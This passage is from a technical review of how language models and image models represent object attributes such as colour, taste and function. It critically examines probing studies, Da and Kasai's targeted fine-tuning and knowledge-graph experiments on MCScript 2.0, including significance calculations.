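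In the last task, the object is missing. Someone who reads "She plugged in her robot" can infer that the robot uses electricity, but hardly anyone writes that things that get plugged in use electricity, because the action already implies it. A model that has only learned which words go together can connect a toaster with both plugging in and electricity. To connect plugging in with electricity, it has to combine those two associations or learn the general rule. Forbes, Holtzman and Choi conclude that BERT is good at making associations but poor at inference.

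BERT nearly matches the human expert by micro F1, but when F1 is calculated separately for each attribute and then averaged, the expert scores 0.67 and BERT 0.25. The expert labelled only 50 examples, about one per attribute, so the expert's average is very unstable. The expert also did not see the photographs. BERT's low scores suggest that the task is hard for it, but part of the difficulty may be that some questions have no clear answer unless the object is specified, such as whether something a person picks up is squishy.

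In this task, accuracy was highest for functional attributes and generally lower and more erratic for perceptual ones. Forbes, Holtzman and Choi suggest that people write about perceptual attributes with general verbs such as "see" and "feel", which apply to almost any object. These verbs give much less information about an object's perceptual attributes than a verb like "cut" gives about its function.

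They also checked whether BERT did better on more common words, using word counts from about a trillion words of web text, and found no correlation for either attributes or actions. Reporting bias predicts that rarely mentioned attributes should be harder, but this result is weak evidence against it because they did not count how often text connects a particular action with a particular attribute. *Sharp*, for example, is common in text about turns, pains and suits, which doesn't help a model link sharpness with cutting. With only 50 attributes, the test could also have missed a weak correlation.

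They concluded from the missing correlation that physical reasoning would require new model designs rather than more data. GPT-3 and PaLM later did much better on colour without a fundamentally new design, but naming an object's typical colour requires less inference than connecting actions with attributes.

### Image models and text models compared

If text lacks perceptual information in particular, models trained on images should have their biggest advantage on perceptual attributes. Oneata and colleagues tested this with labels they had collected from GPT-4o. Their dataset, McRae×THINGS, takes its objects from THINGS, a collection of object images. GPT-4o answered more than half a million questions, at a cost of about $128. For ten sample attributes, the researchers checked the cases where people had listed the attribute, and GPT-4o agreed in 94–100% of them. This check would not catch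 attributes that GPT-4o wrongly added.

The text models' vector for an object came from its name, usually averaged over ten sentences. The image models' vector was an average over photographs of the object. The table shows the probes' average selectivity over chance guessing, in points.

| Model | Training data | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, before training | none | 15.4 |
| GloVe | text | 39.1 |
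| DINOv2 | images | 44.5 |
| DeBERTa v3 | text | 45.5 |
| Gemma | text | 49.8 |
| SigLIP | images paired with text | 50.1 |

The best text model and the best image model score almost the same. DINOv2 scores higher than GloVe, even though it was trained on 142 million images without captions or labels. An untrained network also scores well above chance, because photographs of similar objects have similar colours and outlines.

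The image models did well on functional and encyclopedic attributes as well as on perceptual ones, generally outperforming the static vectors and, to some extent, Gemma and DeBERTa v3. Pictures do not directly show that something grows on trees or that people eat it. Oneata and colleagues suspect that the probes relied partly on the object's class, and their results for single attributes support this.

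| Attribute | Gemma (text) | Swin-V2 (images) | CLIP (image side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| has 4 legs | 75.7 | 78.5 | 76.6 |
| tastes sweet | 71.8 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| made of wood | 49.7 | 46.1 | 47.8 |
| is dangerous | 51.0 | 38.7 | 44.8 |

Swin-V2 does as well as Gemma on sweetness, even though photographs don't show taste, because nearly all sweet things are foods and foods look alike. Dangerous things belong to many different classes, and the text model leads by 12 points on danger. The errors are also consistent with this explanation. Both image models predicted that a tablecloth has four legs, probably because tables appear in its photographs, and all the models predicted four legs for a kangaroo.

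To measure the shortcut, Oneata and colleagues calculated what share of each attribute's objects belongs to a single class, such as food or animals. This share correlated with the attribute's selectivity at 0.54 for Gemma and 0.56 for both GloVe and SigLIP. Squaring these correlations suggests that the share accounts for about 30% of the variation in selectivity among attributes, which is a lot for a measure that ignores what the attribute is. The easiest types of attribute were taxonomic, visual motion and taste, and many motion and taste attributes apply only to animals or foods.

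Average scores by category are a poor test of reporting bias. Taste should be one of the categories most affected by it, yet taste is among the easiest because the probe only has to recognise food. A better test would compare objects within one class, for example by testing whether the probe can identify which fruits are sour.

The text models did slightly better than the image models on Binder's ratings. Gemma's typical error was 0.67 points and SigLIP's was 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 6. Sound was the hardest dimension for most models. This is consistent with a lack of sensory data, since neither photographs nor text contain sounds, though text does describe some.

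### Asking models about the senses

Researchers have also asked large models directly how strongly people experience things through each sense. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings of about 4,442 words by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini with those of thousands of people. Six of the 18 dimensions rated concern the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it. Five concern actions with parts of the body, such as the hand or the mouth. The other seven, called non-sensorimotor, include pleasantness, size and concreteness.

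Xu and colleagues measured how well each model agreed with individual people and how well those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of cases in which they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower than the people's.

| Kind of dimension | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini together |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
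| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

All four models show the same downward trend, but the title fits GPT-4 less well than the others. For vision and touch, GPT-4 agreed with individual people better than those people agreed with one another. This standard is lenient because individual ratings are noisy, so a model that gives roughly average answers will beat a typical person. The other three models still failed to meet it on every sensory dimension.

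GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions most closely related to vision. How closely a dimension relates to vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement across the 18 dimensions, but only 26% when they compared Gemini with PaLM. The models in each pair differ in much more than images, so this is at best suggestive evidence that images helped. Xu and colleagues consider two explanations for the weakness on the motor dimensions. People seldom describe the movements involved (reporting bias), and these dimensions may depend more on bodily experience. Their data cannot separate the two.

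A newer result shows how much such ratings depend on the way a model answers. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model that also accepts images. Its visual ratings were almost uncorrelated with human ones (−0.08), although GPT-4 had done especially well on vision. After the model was fine-tuned on human ratings of 2,358 words, its correlation with human ratings of 1,572 other words exceeded 0.8 for seven of the eleven sensory and motor dimensions. The correlation for touch rose from 0.32 to 0.83, but for taste it rose only from 0.36 to 0.56.

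Ratings of some words cannot teach a model how the things named by other words feel to the touch, so the model probably already had most of the necessary information and learned from fine-tuning how to turn it into a rating. Training on Dutch ratings also improved the model's English ratings, which supports this reading. Training in a question-and-answer format barely helped, which Wu and colleagues take to mean that the form of the task matters as well as exposure to human judgments.

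The information may still be rather general. In the human ratings that Xu and colleagues used, visual strength correlates with concreteness at 0.62, and models rate concreteness well, so a fine-tuned model could predict many visual ratings by treating concrete things as visible. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) says the models' difficulty with isolated words is consistent with their being limited by a lack of sensory experience, but notes that fine-tuning can substantially improve the ratings.

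These measures, like Binder's ratings, do not test specific attributes such as sourness. Tikhomirova and Wulff's 58 features include six sensory and seven motor measures of this general kind, so their probes of newer models such as Qwen3-32B have the same limit. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### Category by category

Taxonomic attributes are the strongest category across methods. They score highest in static vectors, in Da and Kasai's probes of BERT and in the sentence comparisons of Misra and colleagues, and they are among the easiest in McRae×THINGS. Objects that share a category such as fruit or tool also tend to resemble each other, which raises the scores but makes them weaker evidence that the embeddings encode the category as a separate fact about the object.

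Visual attributes rank differently across studies. They come second by median in Da and Kasai's results, but behind functional and encyclopedic attributes in Weir and colleagues' word-prediction test. The category is too varied to judge as a whole. Small text-trained models are consistently poor at naming typical colours, but this weakness had mostly disappeared in the largest ones of 2022. BERT's apparent failure on shape was largely due to the prompts.

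The other perceptual attributes, such as taste, smell and texture, are the most likely to be a real and lasting weakness. Models did worst on them in the sentence comparisons, which forced a choice between similar objects, and most of the large models that Xu and colleagues tested did poorly at rating the senses. Most of the contrary evidence comes from probes, where recognising that an object is food is enough to predict taste. GPT-4's ratings are a more serious exception, but they are about how strongly people use a sense rather than what they perceive with it.

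Functional attributes are fairly easy to associate with a named object. Whether they score higher than visual ones depends on the training text, the test and which attributes are counted as functional. In one study with a small human sample, BERT had difficulty inferring an attribute from an action. This is a separate finding about inference, so a high score for "is used for cutting", which only requires associating the attribute with an object, would not contradict it.

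Encyclopedic attributes had the lowest median in static vectors and in BERT, but they were not the weakest category in the sentence comparisons or in word prediction. The category is so mixed that a low average does not show which kind of knowledge is missing.

Reporting bias is well established in text and explains small models' colour errors better than anything else, but it does not explain the order of the five categories. So far, the best predictor found for an attribute's probe score is the extent to which the objects with that attribute belong to a single class. Word frequency did not predict scores in the one study that tested it. A low score therefore does not reliably show that a model needs more training text about that attribute.

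## Training on text about the missing attributes

Da and Kasai also asked whether BERT's poor representation of some attributes lowers its accuracy on questions about everyday life, and whether training on extra text about those attributes would raise it. If the extra text helped, engineers could use probes to decide what to train on next.

### Stories with missing sentences

They measured accuracy on MCScript 2.0. In one of its stories, the narrator makes an anniversary breakfast with fresh orange juice. The narrator buys about ten oranges, pulls a juicer out from under the sink and squeezes the oranges. One question asks whether the oranges were sliced in half or in eighths. Another asks whether the narrator plugged in the juicer after squeezing the oranges or after removing it from the box. The story doesn't mention slicing, a plug or a box, so readers have to answer from what they know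 about juicers.

Ostermann, Roth and Pinkal (2019) created such gaps for *MCScript2.0*. Crowd workers told stories about 200 everyday activities "as if talking to a child". The researchers picked out roughly every fourth sentence, had other workers write questions about a phrase in it, and hid the sentence. Five people tried to answer each question without seeing the hidden sentence, and each wrote a right answer and a plausible wrong one. A program then chose the wrong answer that was hardest for a simple classifier to tell from the right one.

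The dataset has 19,821 questions on 3,487 texts. The training set has 14,191 of the questions, the development set has 2,020, and the test set has the remaining 3,610, on 632 texts. About half of all the questions require knowledge that the text doesn't give. Five student assistants averaged 97.4%.

The benchmark focuses on what psychologists call scripts, which cover the usual events of an activity, their order, and the people and things involved. Object attributes are only part of this. Knowing that a juicer runs on electricity helps with the question about the plug, but the answer also depends on the order of events, and no attribute of an orange determines how people slice one. Questions about order are also the hardest. *Commonsense Inference in Natural Language Processing (COIN)* (Ostermann, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports on a competition that used the benchmark, in which the best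 system that relied on BERT alone answered 87% of the "what" questions correctly but only 80% of the "when" questions. Training on text about chewy or triangular things seems unlikely to help much with questions about order.

### Do weak attributes go with wrong answers?

Da and Kasai first checked whether BERT did worse on questions that involve its weak attributes. They linked 193 questions in the development set to 92 attributes from their probing experiment. For example, they linked a question about using a camera flash to having a flash, being dark and being light. For each attribute, they compared the probe's fit score with the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT on the linked questions.

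They introduce this comparison as evidence of a correlation, but after plotting the results they write that they see no clear pattern. They observe only that accuracy was less consistent for attributes with fit scores below 50, and that every attribute with high accuracy also had a high fit score.

Chance could easily produce the first observation. There were 193 questions for 92 attributes, so many attributes can have had only two or three each. If BERT answered 82% of questions correctly whatever the attribute, an attribute with two questions would have a 67% chance of scoring 100%, a 30% chance of scoring 50% and a 3% chance of scoring zero. Accuracies would therefore vary widely even if fit scores had no effect. The second observation is not surprising either, because most attributes had high fit scores with BERT.

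The comparison also involves two versions of BERT. The probes used vectors from the pretrained model, while the model that answered the questions had been trained further on thousands of MCScript examples. That training may have added information about some attributes or removed information about others.

The small number of linked questions also limits what better attribute knowledge could achieve. The 193 questions are 9.6% of the development set. If no other questions depend on a CSLB attribute, and BERT gets these wrong at its usual rate of about 18%, then correcting every one of those errors would raise overall accuracy by only 1.7 points. (The true limit may be higher, since Da and Kasai do not explain how they linked questions to attributes and may have missed some.)

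### From a list of attributes to training text

The extra text came from RACE, a collection of English reading-comprehension exams for middle and high schools. Each item consists of a passage, a question and its answers. Da and Kasai's targeted fine-tuning had five steps:

1. List the attributes on which BERT's probes did badly.
2. Reduce all words to their stems, so that *squeaks* and *squeaking* both become *squeak*, and remove frequent words such as "is", "does" and "has" from some attributes.
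3. Keep every RACE item that shares at least one word with a listed attribute, whether in the passage, the question or the answers.
4. Continue BERT's original training on these items, with both of its pretraining tasks.
5. Fine-tune the resulting model on MCScript to choose between the two answers.

Da and Kasai write that this kept about a third of RACE, but by their figures it kept about 44,000 of 97,000 items, or 45%.

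The paper does not give the fit score below which an attribute counted as weak. The cutoff is very unlikely to have been 100, because the attributes that scored below 100 include "does work", "does play" and "is a home". A passage long enough for an exam usually contains *work*, *play* or *home*, so a list with all of these would have kept far more than 45% of the items. The list was probably much shorter, but the paper does not give enough information to reproduce it.

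Matching single words is also a crude way to find text about an attribute. If "is yellow" were on the list, step 3 would keep a passage about a yellow taxi, which teaches BERT nothing about lemons. Because of reporting bias, passages that contain a colour word may even mislead a model about typical colours. And a rare word such as *chewy* will match very few passages, so most of the selected passages probably matched common words.

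Da and Kasai point out that the procedure chooses text without using MCScript, so the same selection could in principle help with other tasks.

### What the extra text added

For comparison, Da and Kasai trained one model on all of RACE and another on a random subset the same size as the selected subset. The table shows accuracy on the MCScript test set.

| Extra training text | Items | Accuracy (%) |
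|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.3 |
| RACE, random subset | 44,000 | 84.0 |
| RACE, selected for weak attributes | 44,000 | 84.5 |
| All of RACE | about 97,000 | 84.3 |
| Humans | – | 97.4 |

Training on the selected text raised accuracy by 2.2 points, while training on the random text raised it by 1.7, so choosing the items by attribute accounts for 0.5 points of the gain. BERT started 15.1 points below the human score. The full gain closes about 15% of that gap, and the part due to selection closes about 3%.

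Da and Kasai emphasise instead that the selected half of RACE did as well as the whole, and they conclude that their method was effective at finding examples related to BERT's deficiencies. But the random half, chosen without any information about deficiencies, came within 0.3 points of the whole. These figures mainly suggest that once a model has trained on half of RACE, the other half adds little, however the halves are chosen.

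The random subset may also have contained more varied text than the selected one, even though both had the same number of items. RACE has roughly 25,000 passages with about four questions each, and an item is one question together with its passage. The selection keeps every question on a passage that contains a matching word, so the selected items probably came from a little under half of the passages, each repeated about four times. If Da and Kasai drew the random items one at a time, a passage with four questions had about a 90% chance of appearing at least once. Having fewer distinct passages could have put the selected text at a disadvantage and hidden a real benefit, or the repetition could have helped. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

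### Can half a point be told from chance?

On 3,610 questions, 0.5 points is 18 questions. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.845 × 0.155 / 3,610) ≈ 0.006

or 0.6 points. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 0.86 points. The 95% interval for the benefit of selection would then run from −1.2 to 2.2 points, so the data would be compatible with a small harm as well as with a benefit several times larger than the one observed.

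Both models answered the same questions, however, which allows a more sensitive test. Questions that both got right or both got wrong don't help to separate them. Let *b* be the number of questions that only the model with selected text got right, and *c* the number that only the model with random text got right. If selection made no difference, each of these questions would be equally likely to fall on either side, and

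*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

would lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. Here *b* − *c* is 18, so the difference is significant only if *b* + *c* is at most 84. The models would have had to differ on no more than 2.3% of the questions, which means making over 90% of their mistakes on the same ones. Two models that trained on different text probably differ more than that. At 8%, for instance, *z* would be about 1.1.

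Even this calculation is somewhat generous, because it treats the questions as independent. There are between five and six per text, and a model that misunderstands a story may get several of them wrong at once.

Da and Kasai report no significance test. Ostermann, Zhang and colleagues ran a paired test on the competition's results and found no significant difference between the top two systems, which scored 90.6% and 90.5%. The smallest difference they report as significant was 1.8 points, between the last-placed system and the best baseline. No two systems were half a point apart, so the competition did not directly test a difference of that size.

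The full gain of 2.2 points is better supported. It is about two and a half times its standard error, even if the calculation ignores the pairing, so the model that Da and Kasai trained with extra exam text was probably better at MCScript than the one they trained without it. Repeating the training on the same text might not give the same gain, because fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the starting weights of the added output layer and the order of the examples. Da and Kasai give a single figure for each condition.

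### A second team with the same model and text

*BLCU-NLP at COIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports almost the same comparison by another team in the competition. The team continued BERT Large's original training on one extra collection of text at a time, then fine-tuned the model on MCScript 2.0. For RACE, they added one randomly chosen question and its answer to the end of each passage. The table gives accuracy on the 2,020 development questions.

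| Extra training text | Content | Passages | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 84.8 |
| RACE | school exams | 25,000 | 84.9 |
| ReCoRD | news | 80,000 | 85.9 |
| DES | everyday stories | 500 | 83.9 |
| InScript | everyday stories | 1,000 | 83.6 |
| MCScript, first version | everyday stories | 2,100 | 83.6 |
| ROCStories | short everyday stories | 3,000 | 83.5 |

Training on all of RACE added 0.1 points here, compared with 2.0 in Da and Kasai's experiment. The two starting points are probably close, despite the different reported scores. The team's final system scored 86.6% on the development set and 84.2% on the test set. A similar drop would take their plain BERT from 84.8% to about 82.4%, almost exactly Da and Kasai's figure.

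The development set is small, so the difference between two models' scores on it has a standard error of about 1.1 points if the scores are treated as independent. The two results for RACE are therefore compatible with each other and with a true benefit of about one point. The evidence that RACE gives a two-point benefit is weaker than it appears from Da and Kasai's table alone, and the evidence for any smaller benefit from choosing among RACE's items is weaker still.

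The other rows don't fit well with the idea that the gains come from relevant content. The four collections of everyday stories resemble the benchmark most closely, yet all of them lowered accuracy. News text, which has little to do with juicers or camping trips, gave the best result. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that the story collections were too small or their passages too short, which is plausible, since ReCoRD has 80,000 passages and DES only 500. Most of these differences could also be noise. Combining RACE with ReCoRD gave 85.0%, lower than ReCoRD alone, which is hard to explain if both collections help.

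### Steps that nobody measured

The argument for targeted fine-tuning is that text about weak attributes should improve BERT's information about them, which should then raise benchmark accuracy. Da and Kasai measured only the final accuracy. They did not run the probes again after training on RACE, so there is no evidence that "is chewy" or any other weak attribute became easier to read from BERT's vectors. If the fit scores did not change, the gain in accuracy must have had another cause.

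The form of the text is another possible explanation. RACE and MCScript both consist of passages with questions and answers, so training on RACE could make BERT better at this format, whatever the passages are about. The top three teams in the competition all used RACE. Da and Kasai tried no other source, such as recipes or product manuals, which would have supplied facts about objects without the exam questions.

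They also report only the overall accuracy, although the benchmark labels which questions readers can answer from the text and which require outside knowledge. Better attribute knowledge should mainly help with the second kind, whereas an equal gain on both would suggest better reading comprehension. They don't break the results down by attribute category either, although they did so for the fit scores. The extra text might have helped with visual attributes but not encyclopedic ones.

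### Later ways of choosing training text

Random selection is hard to beat, but *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) improved on it by an average of 2.8 points. It chooses text on which models' prediction errors are a good guide to their benchmark scores, without using a list of gaps in the models' knowledge.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, asked when selecting training text helps. They distinguish advancement, where the model reaches a better final result, from acceleration, where it reaches the same result with less text. They conclude that selection leads to advancement only if there is a mismatch between the available text and the target, the kind of text the model should do well on, and the selection reduces it.

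In one experiment, researchers continued training a model with 1.1 billion parameters on web pages about mathematics, keeping 60% of the text. Some methods for selecting the text used a sample of the target data, which was either more web pages of the same kind or a collection of mathematical exercises. Other methods ignored the target. The table shows accuracy averaged over eight benchmarks and five runs. Before this training, the model scored 12.4%.

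| Text used for training | Target: similar web pages (%) | Target: exercises (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Random 60% | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Three methods that ignore the target | 14.3–14.9 | 14.3–14.9 |
| RHO-1, which uses the target | 14.5 | 27.1 |
| BLADE, which uses the target | 17.5 | 31.3 |

The best method was barely better than using all the data when there was no mismatch, but it nearly doubled the accuracy when there was one. The methods that ignored the target did worse than random selection in both cases.

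Wang and colleagues also propose a way to detect the mismatch before selecting anything. They train a model on the whole pool of text and compare its average loss *L*, which measures how badly it predicts a text, on the target and on the pool. They then subtract the same difference for a reference model that has not trained on the pool, since one kind of text may simply be harder to predict than another:

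Δ = |(*L*<sub>target</sub> − *L*<sub>pool</sub>) − (*L*<sub>target</sub><sup>ref</sup> − *L*<sub>pool</sub><sup>ref</sup>)|

Δ was 0.016 for the similar web pages and 0.158 for the exercises. Moving the target in steps from the web pages to the exercises raised Δ, and the gain from BLADE rose with it, from 0.3 to 14.1 points.

In Da and Kasai's experiment, there was probably a mismatch for selection to reduce, because exam passages differ from stories about breakfast. But picking items that contain attribute words does not make RACE more like MCScript. Da and Kasai count their method's independence from the benchmark as an advantage, yet it may be why the method barely beat random selection. They also conclude that half the text gives equal accuracy, but this would be a case of acceleration, which tends to matter less as training goes on. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, with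 no mismatch, one method was well ahead of an even mixture of sources partway through training but had lost its lead by the end.

However, a mismatch between two bodies of text is different from a gap in a model's knowledge. Three other studies are closer to Da and Kasai's idea of finding a model's weakness and writing or choosing text to fix it.

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) includes the test that Da and Kasai omitted. It questioned two models on background knowledge that a set of documents assumes, trained them on synthetic textbooks covering that background, and repeated the questions. Accuracy rose from 43.8% to 54.5% for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 68.6% to 72.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training on the textbooks also helped the models learn from the documents themselves. It improved their inferences more than training on related material from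 works the documents cite, but the cited material helped more with plain facts.

The study then checked whether the helpful text simply contained the answers. The cited works contained the factual answers about twice as often as the textbooks, which may explain part of their advantage on facts. But the textbooks contained the answers to the inference questions no more often than the cited works did, so word overlap can't explain why the textbooks helped more with inference. A similar check would be valuable for Da and Kasai's selection, which relies entirely on word overlap.

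*EvalTree* (2025) finds weaknesses in a model's benchmark results and has another language model write training examples that target them. The comparison included examples written from a general description of the benchmark and examples guided by other methods of finding weaknesses. The second control tests whether the diagnosis was right, not just whether having one helps. Training on the examples guided by *EvalTree* worked slightly better than training on data drawn directly from the questions used for the diagnosis. But the weaknesses came from the benchmark itself, so this result is no evidence that a separate list, such as poorly captured CSLB attributes, would be as useful.

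Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, look for gaps in a set of training examples. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's vectors down into many separate features, most of them inactive for any given text. If *F*<sub>task</sub> is the set of relevant features that a large sample of text for the task activates, and *F*<sub>data</sub> is the set that the training examples activate, then

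coverage = |*F*<sub>data</sub>| / |*F*<sub>task</sub>|

For each missing feature, a language model writes some candidate examples. The autoencoder identifies one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, and the language model uses this pair to guide further examples. Feature coverage correlated at 0.95 with performance on the task. On a test of following instructions, training on 2,000 of these examples worked about as well as training on 300,000 from an earlier method.

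The saving is large, but the model can already represent the missing features, since the autoencoder finds them in the model's own vectors. The new examples seem to teach the model to use these features. Da and Kasai instead assumed that BERT lacked the information and needed text to supply it. The low fit scores probably partly reflect the probes and labels, so some of the attributes Da and Kasai targeted may not have been missing.

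### An experiment that could settle it

None of these later studies tested attributes of objects. A better version of Da and Kasai's experiment would start with probes that receive only the object, in a neutral sentence, and pick perhaps sixty attributes with low scores and enough positive examples. The researchers would randomly split these attributes into two halves, train BERT on text about one half only, and run all the probes again. If the text works, scores should improve more for the attributes it covered. The random split should roughly balance the two halves in how common the attributes are and how closely they follow object classes.

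The passages would have to state or imply that a particular object has the attribute, not just contain the word. They should leave out some of the objects that have it, so that the probes can test whether BERT has learned something about sour things in general or only memorised that lemons are sour. Other copies of BERT would each train on the same number of distinct passages, either chosen at random, about attributes that BERT already captures well, or similar to MCScript's stories. Each version would need at least five training runs.

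For the benchmark, the researchers should decide before training which questions depend on the chosen attributes, and compare the models on those. This makes a small effect much easier to detect. The test set contains about 345 attribute questions if their share is the same as in the development set. Suppose again that two models differ on 8% of questions. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 17 questions over the whole test set, so a lead of 18 could easily arise by chance. Among the 345 attribute questions, the typical chance difference would be about five, so a lead of 18 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Da and Kasai could have made this comparison with the models they had already trained.

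## Adding knowledge graphs, images and attribute lists

Few of the exam passages picked by single words state facts such as that lemons are yellow, so training BERT on them teaches it these facts only indirectly. Da and Kasai's second method uses knowledge graphs, which list such facts explicitly. Later researchers have turned graph facts into training text and quiz questions, and have trained BERT on captioned photographs and on the property norms themselves. Any of these methods might improve a model's information about attributes, its benchmark score, or both, but most of the studies measured only one.

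### Relations as an extra input

Da and Kasai used ConceptNet and two other graphs: WebChild, whose makers extracted its facts automatically, and ATOMIC, which covers everyday events and people's reasons for acting. For each MCScript question, their program does the following:

1. It looks for pairs of words in the prompt that a graph links. A story about a family dinner contains *eat* and *dinner*, for example, which ConceptNet links by the relation "at location".
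2. It gives the word where the link starts a vector of 10 numbers that stands for the type of relation. If a word has several links, it picks one at random.
3. With three graphs, each word gets 30 numbers. An LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time, runs over them in both directions and produces one vector for the whole prompt.
4. It joins this vector to BERT's [CLS] vector and scores the answer from the combination.

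The relation vectors start out random. Training adjusts them together with the LSTM and all of BERT's weights.

| Added to BERT | Accuracy (%) | Extra questions right, of 3,610 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3 | – |
| ATOMIC | 82.5 | 7 |
| WebChild | 82.7 | 14 |
| ConceptNet | 83.1 | 29 |
| All three graphs | 83.3 | 36 |
| All three graphs and the selected RACE text | 85.5 | 116 |

Da and Kasai attribute ATOMIC's small gain to its long phrases, which seldom match the words of a story. But the differences between the graphs are too small to rank them. Together, the three graphs added one point both to plain BERT and to the BERT trained on selected RACE text. In a paired test, a lead of that size (36 questions) is significant only if the two models differ on at most 9.3% of questions, which is plausible but unknown. The gain appeared twice, which is mildly encouraging, but both comparisons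 used the same test questions.

The method adds types of relation and never the attributes themselves. If ConceptNet links *lemon* to *yellow* and *snow* to *white* by "has property", both links produce the same 10 numbers. The form of the classifier narrows the graphs' contribution further. Assuming the usual single output layer, the score of an answer *a* is

*s*(*a*) = **w**<sub>1</sub>·**h**(*a*) + **w**<sub>2</sub>·**g**(*a*) + *b*

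where **h** is the [CLS] vector and **g** is the LSTM's output. The model chooses the answer with the higher score, so the graphs matter only through **w**<sub>2</sub>·(**g**(*a*<sub>1</sub>) − **g**(*a*<sub>2</sub>)). If all the links were between words of the story and the question, **g** would be the same for both answers and would cancel out. The graphs can therefore help only when they link a word in one of the answers to something else in the prompt.

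Suppose a story mentions a lemon and the two answers are "yellow" and "blue". A lookup in the graph marks "yellow" but not "blue", which is a useful hint, but BERT's own vectors don't necessarily contain any more information about lemons afterwards. ConceptNet relations had raised the median fit score in the same way, by supplying evidence about a particular pair of words.

As with the RACE text, Da and Kasai did not rerun their probes or check whether the extra correct answers involved weak attributes. They also did not shuffle the relation types among the linked pairs, which would have tested whether the relation type matters or only the existence of a link.

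### Graph facts in adapters

Another option is to turn the graph into text and train the model on it. The risk is that heavy training on artificial sentences overwrites what BERT learned from books and Wikipedia. Lauscher, Majewska and colleagues (2020), in *Common Sense or World Knowledge?*, avoided this with adapters, which are small networks inserted into a model whose original weights stay fixed while the adapters train. For a layer's vectors **X**, an adapter computes

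Adapter(**X**) = **X** + *f*(**XW**<sub>d</sub> + **b**<sub>d</sub>)**W**<sub>u</sub> + **b**<sub>u</sub>

The matrix **W**<sub>d</sub> compresses each vector from 768 numbers to 64, *f* is a simple nonlinear function, and **W**<sub>u</sub> expands the result back to 768. The adapter then adds this correction to the original vector. Two adapters in each of the smaller BERT's 12 layers add about 2.4 million weights, roughly 2% of the model.

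The researchers generated text from ConceptNet by following random paths through the graph and writing out each step, which produced passages such as "alcoholism causes stigma. stigma is used in the context of christianity." They trained one set of adapters to fill in masked words in this text, and another on Open Mind Common Sense (OMCS), a collection of sentences that much of ConceptNet came from. They then fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a group of language-understanding tasks. GLUE includes a diagnostic set in which the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and each item is labeled with the knowledge it requires. Scores on this set are correlations between the model's predictions and the correct answers, multiplied by 100.

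| Adapter training | GLUE average | World knowledge | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1 | 10.3 | 29.0 |
| OMCS, 25,000 steps | 75.0 | 25.3 | 28.5 |
| OMCS, 100,000 steps | 75.3 | 17.3 | 24.5 |
| ConceptNet, 50,000 steps | 75.5 | 21.1 | 25.6 |
| ConceptNet, 100,000 steps | 74.6 | 25.6 | 24.4 |

The average score barely changed, while the score for world knowledge roughly doubled and the score for common sense fell. Lauscher and colleagues explain the contrast by what the labels mean. One "world knowledge" item requires knowing that a roadster is a car, which is in ConceptNet and would count as a taxonomic attribute in CSLB. The "common sense" items need looser inferences that no single link in a graph supplies, for instance that if someone's jokes reveal their character, anyone who believed the jokes would know who that person was.

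This is better evidence than Da and Kasai's that added facts improve answers, because the gains occurred on the kind of item that the graph covers. But the score for OMCS fell from 25.3 to 17.3 with more training, so these small categories are probably noisy. Lauscher and colleagues also don't report results for adapters trained on ordinary text, which would have separated the effect of the facts from the effect of extra training. The diagnostic set has no category for colour, taste or texture.

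### Questions generated from graphs

*Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering* (2020) investigates a more direct approach, which converts graph facts into multiple-choice questions. A template turns the relation into words, and the wrong answers come from facts about other things. *Modularized Transfer Learning with Multiple Knowledge Graphs for Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning* (2022) lists such templates, including "can be used for", "can be made of" and "has property".

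*Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) used this approach to compare 12 kinds of knowledge. The researchers sorted the generated questions by kind, trained a separate copy of RoBERTa Large on each kind, and tested the copies on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of questions with five possible answers. None of the copies trained on CommonsenseQA's own questions. The accuracies after training are averages over three runs. The table also gives the model's accuracy on each kind of generated question before this training. Those questions have three options, so guessing would score 33%.

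| Kind of knowledge | Training questions | Accuracy on this kind before training (%) | CommonsenseQA after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 45.0 |
| Lexical | 107,861 | 90.1 | 49.9 |
| Creation | 304 | 82.4 | 49.9 |
| Taxonomic | 340,609 | 57.0 | 62.6 |
| Quality | 116,593 | 45.5 | 65.7 |
| Temporal | 312,628 | 47.2 | 67.3 |
| Utility | 63,862 | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| All 12 kinds | about 1.7 million | – | 66.2 |

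These gains are far larger than Da and Kasai's, partly because the starting model had not been trained on such questions. The researchers conclude that knowledge of qualities is new and useful to the model, while lexical knowledge (knowledge about words themselves) is almost entirely redundant. This conclusion is similar to Da and Kasai's idea that training should target what a model lacks.

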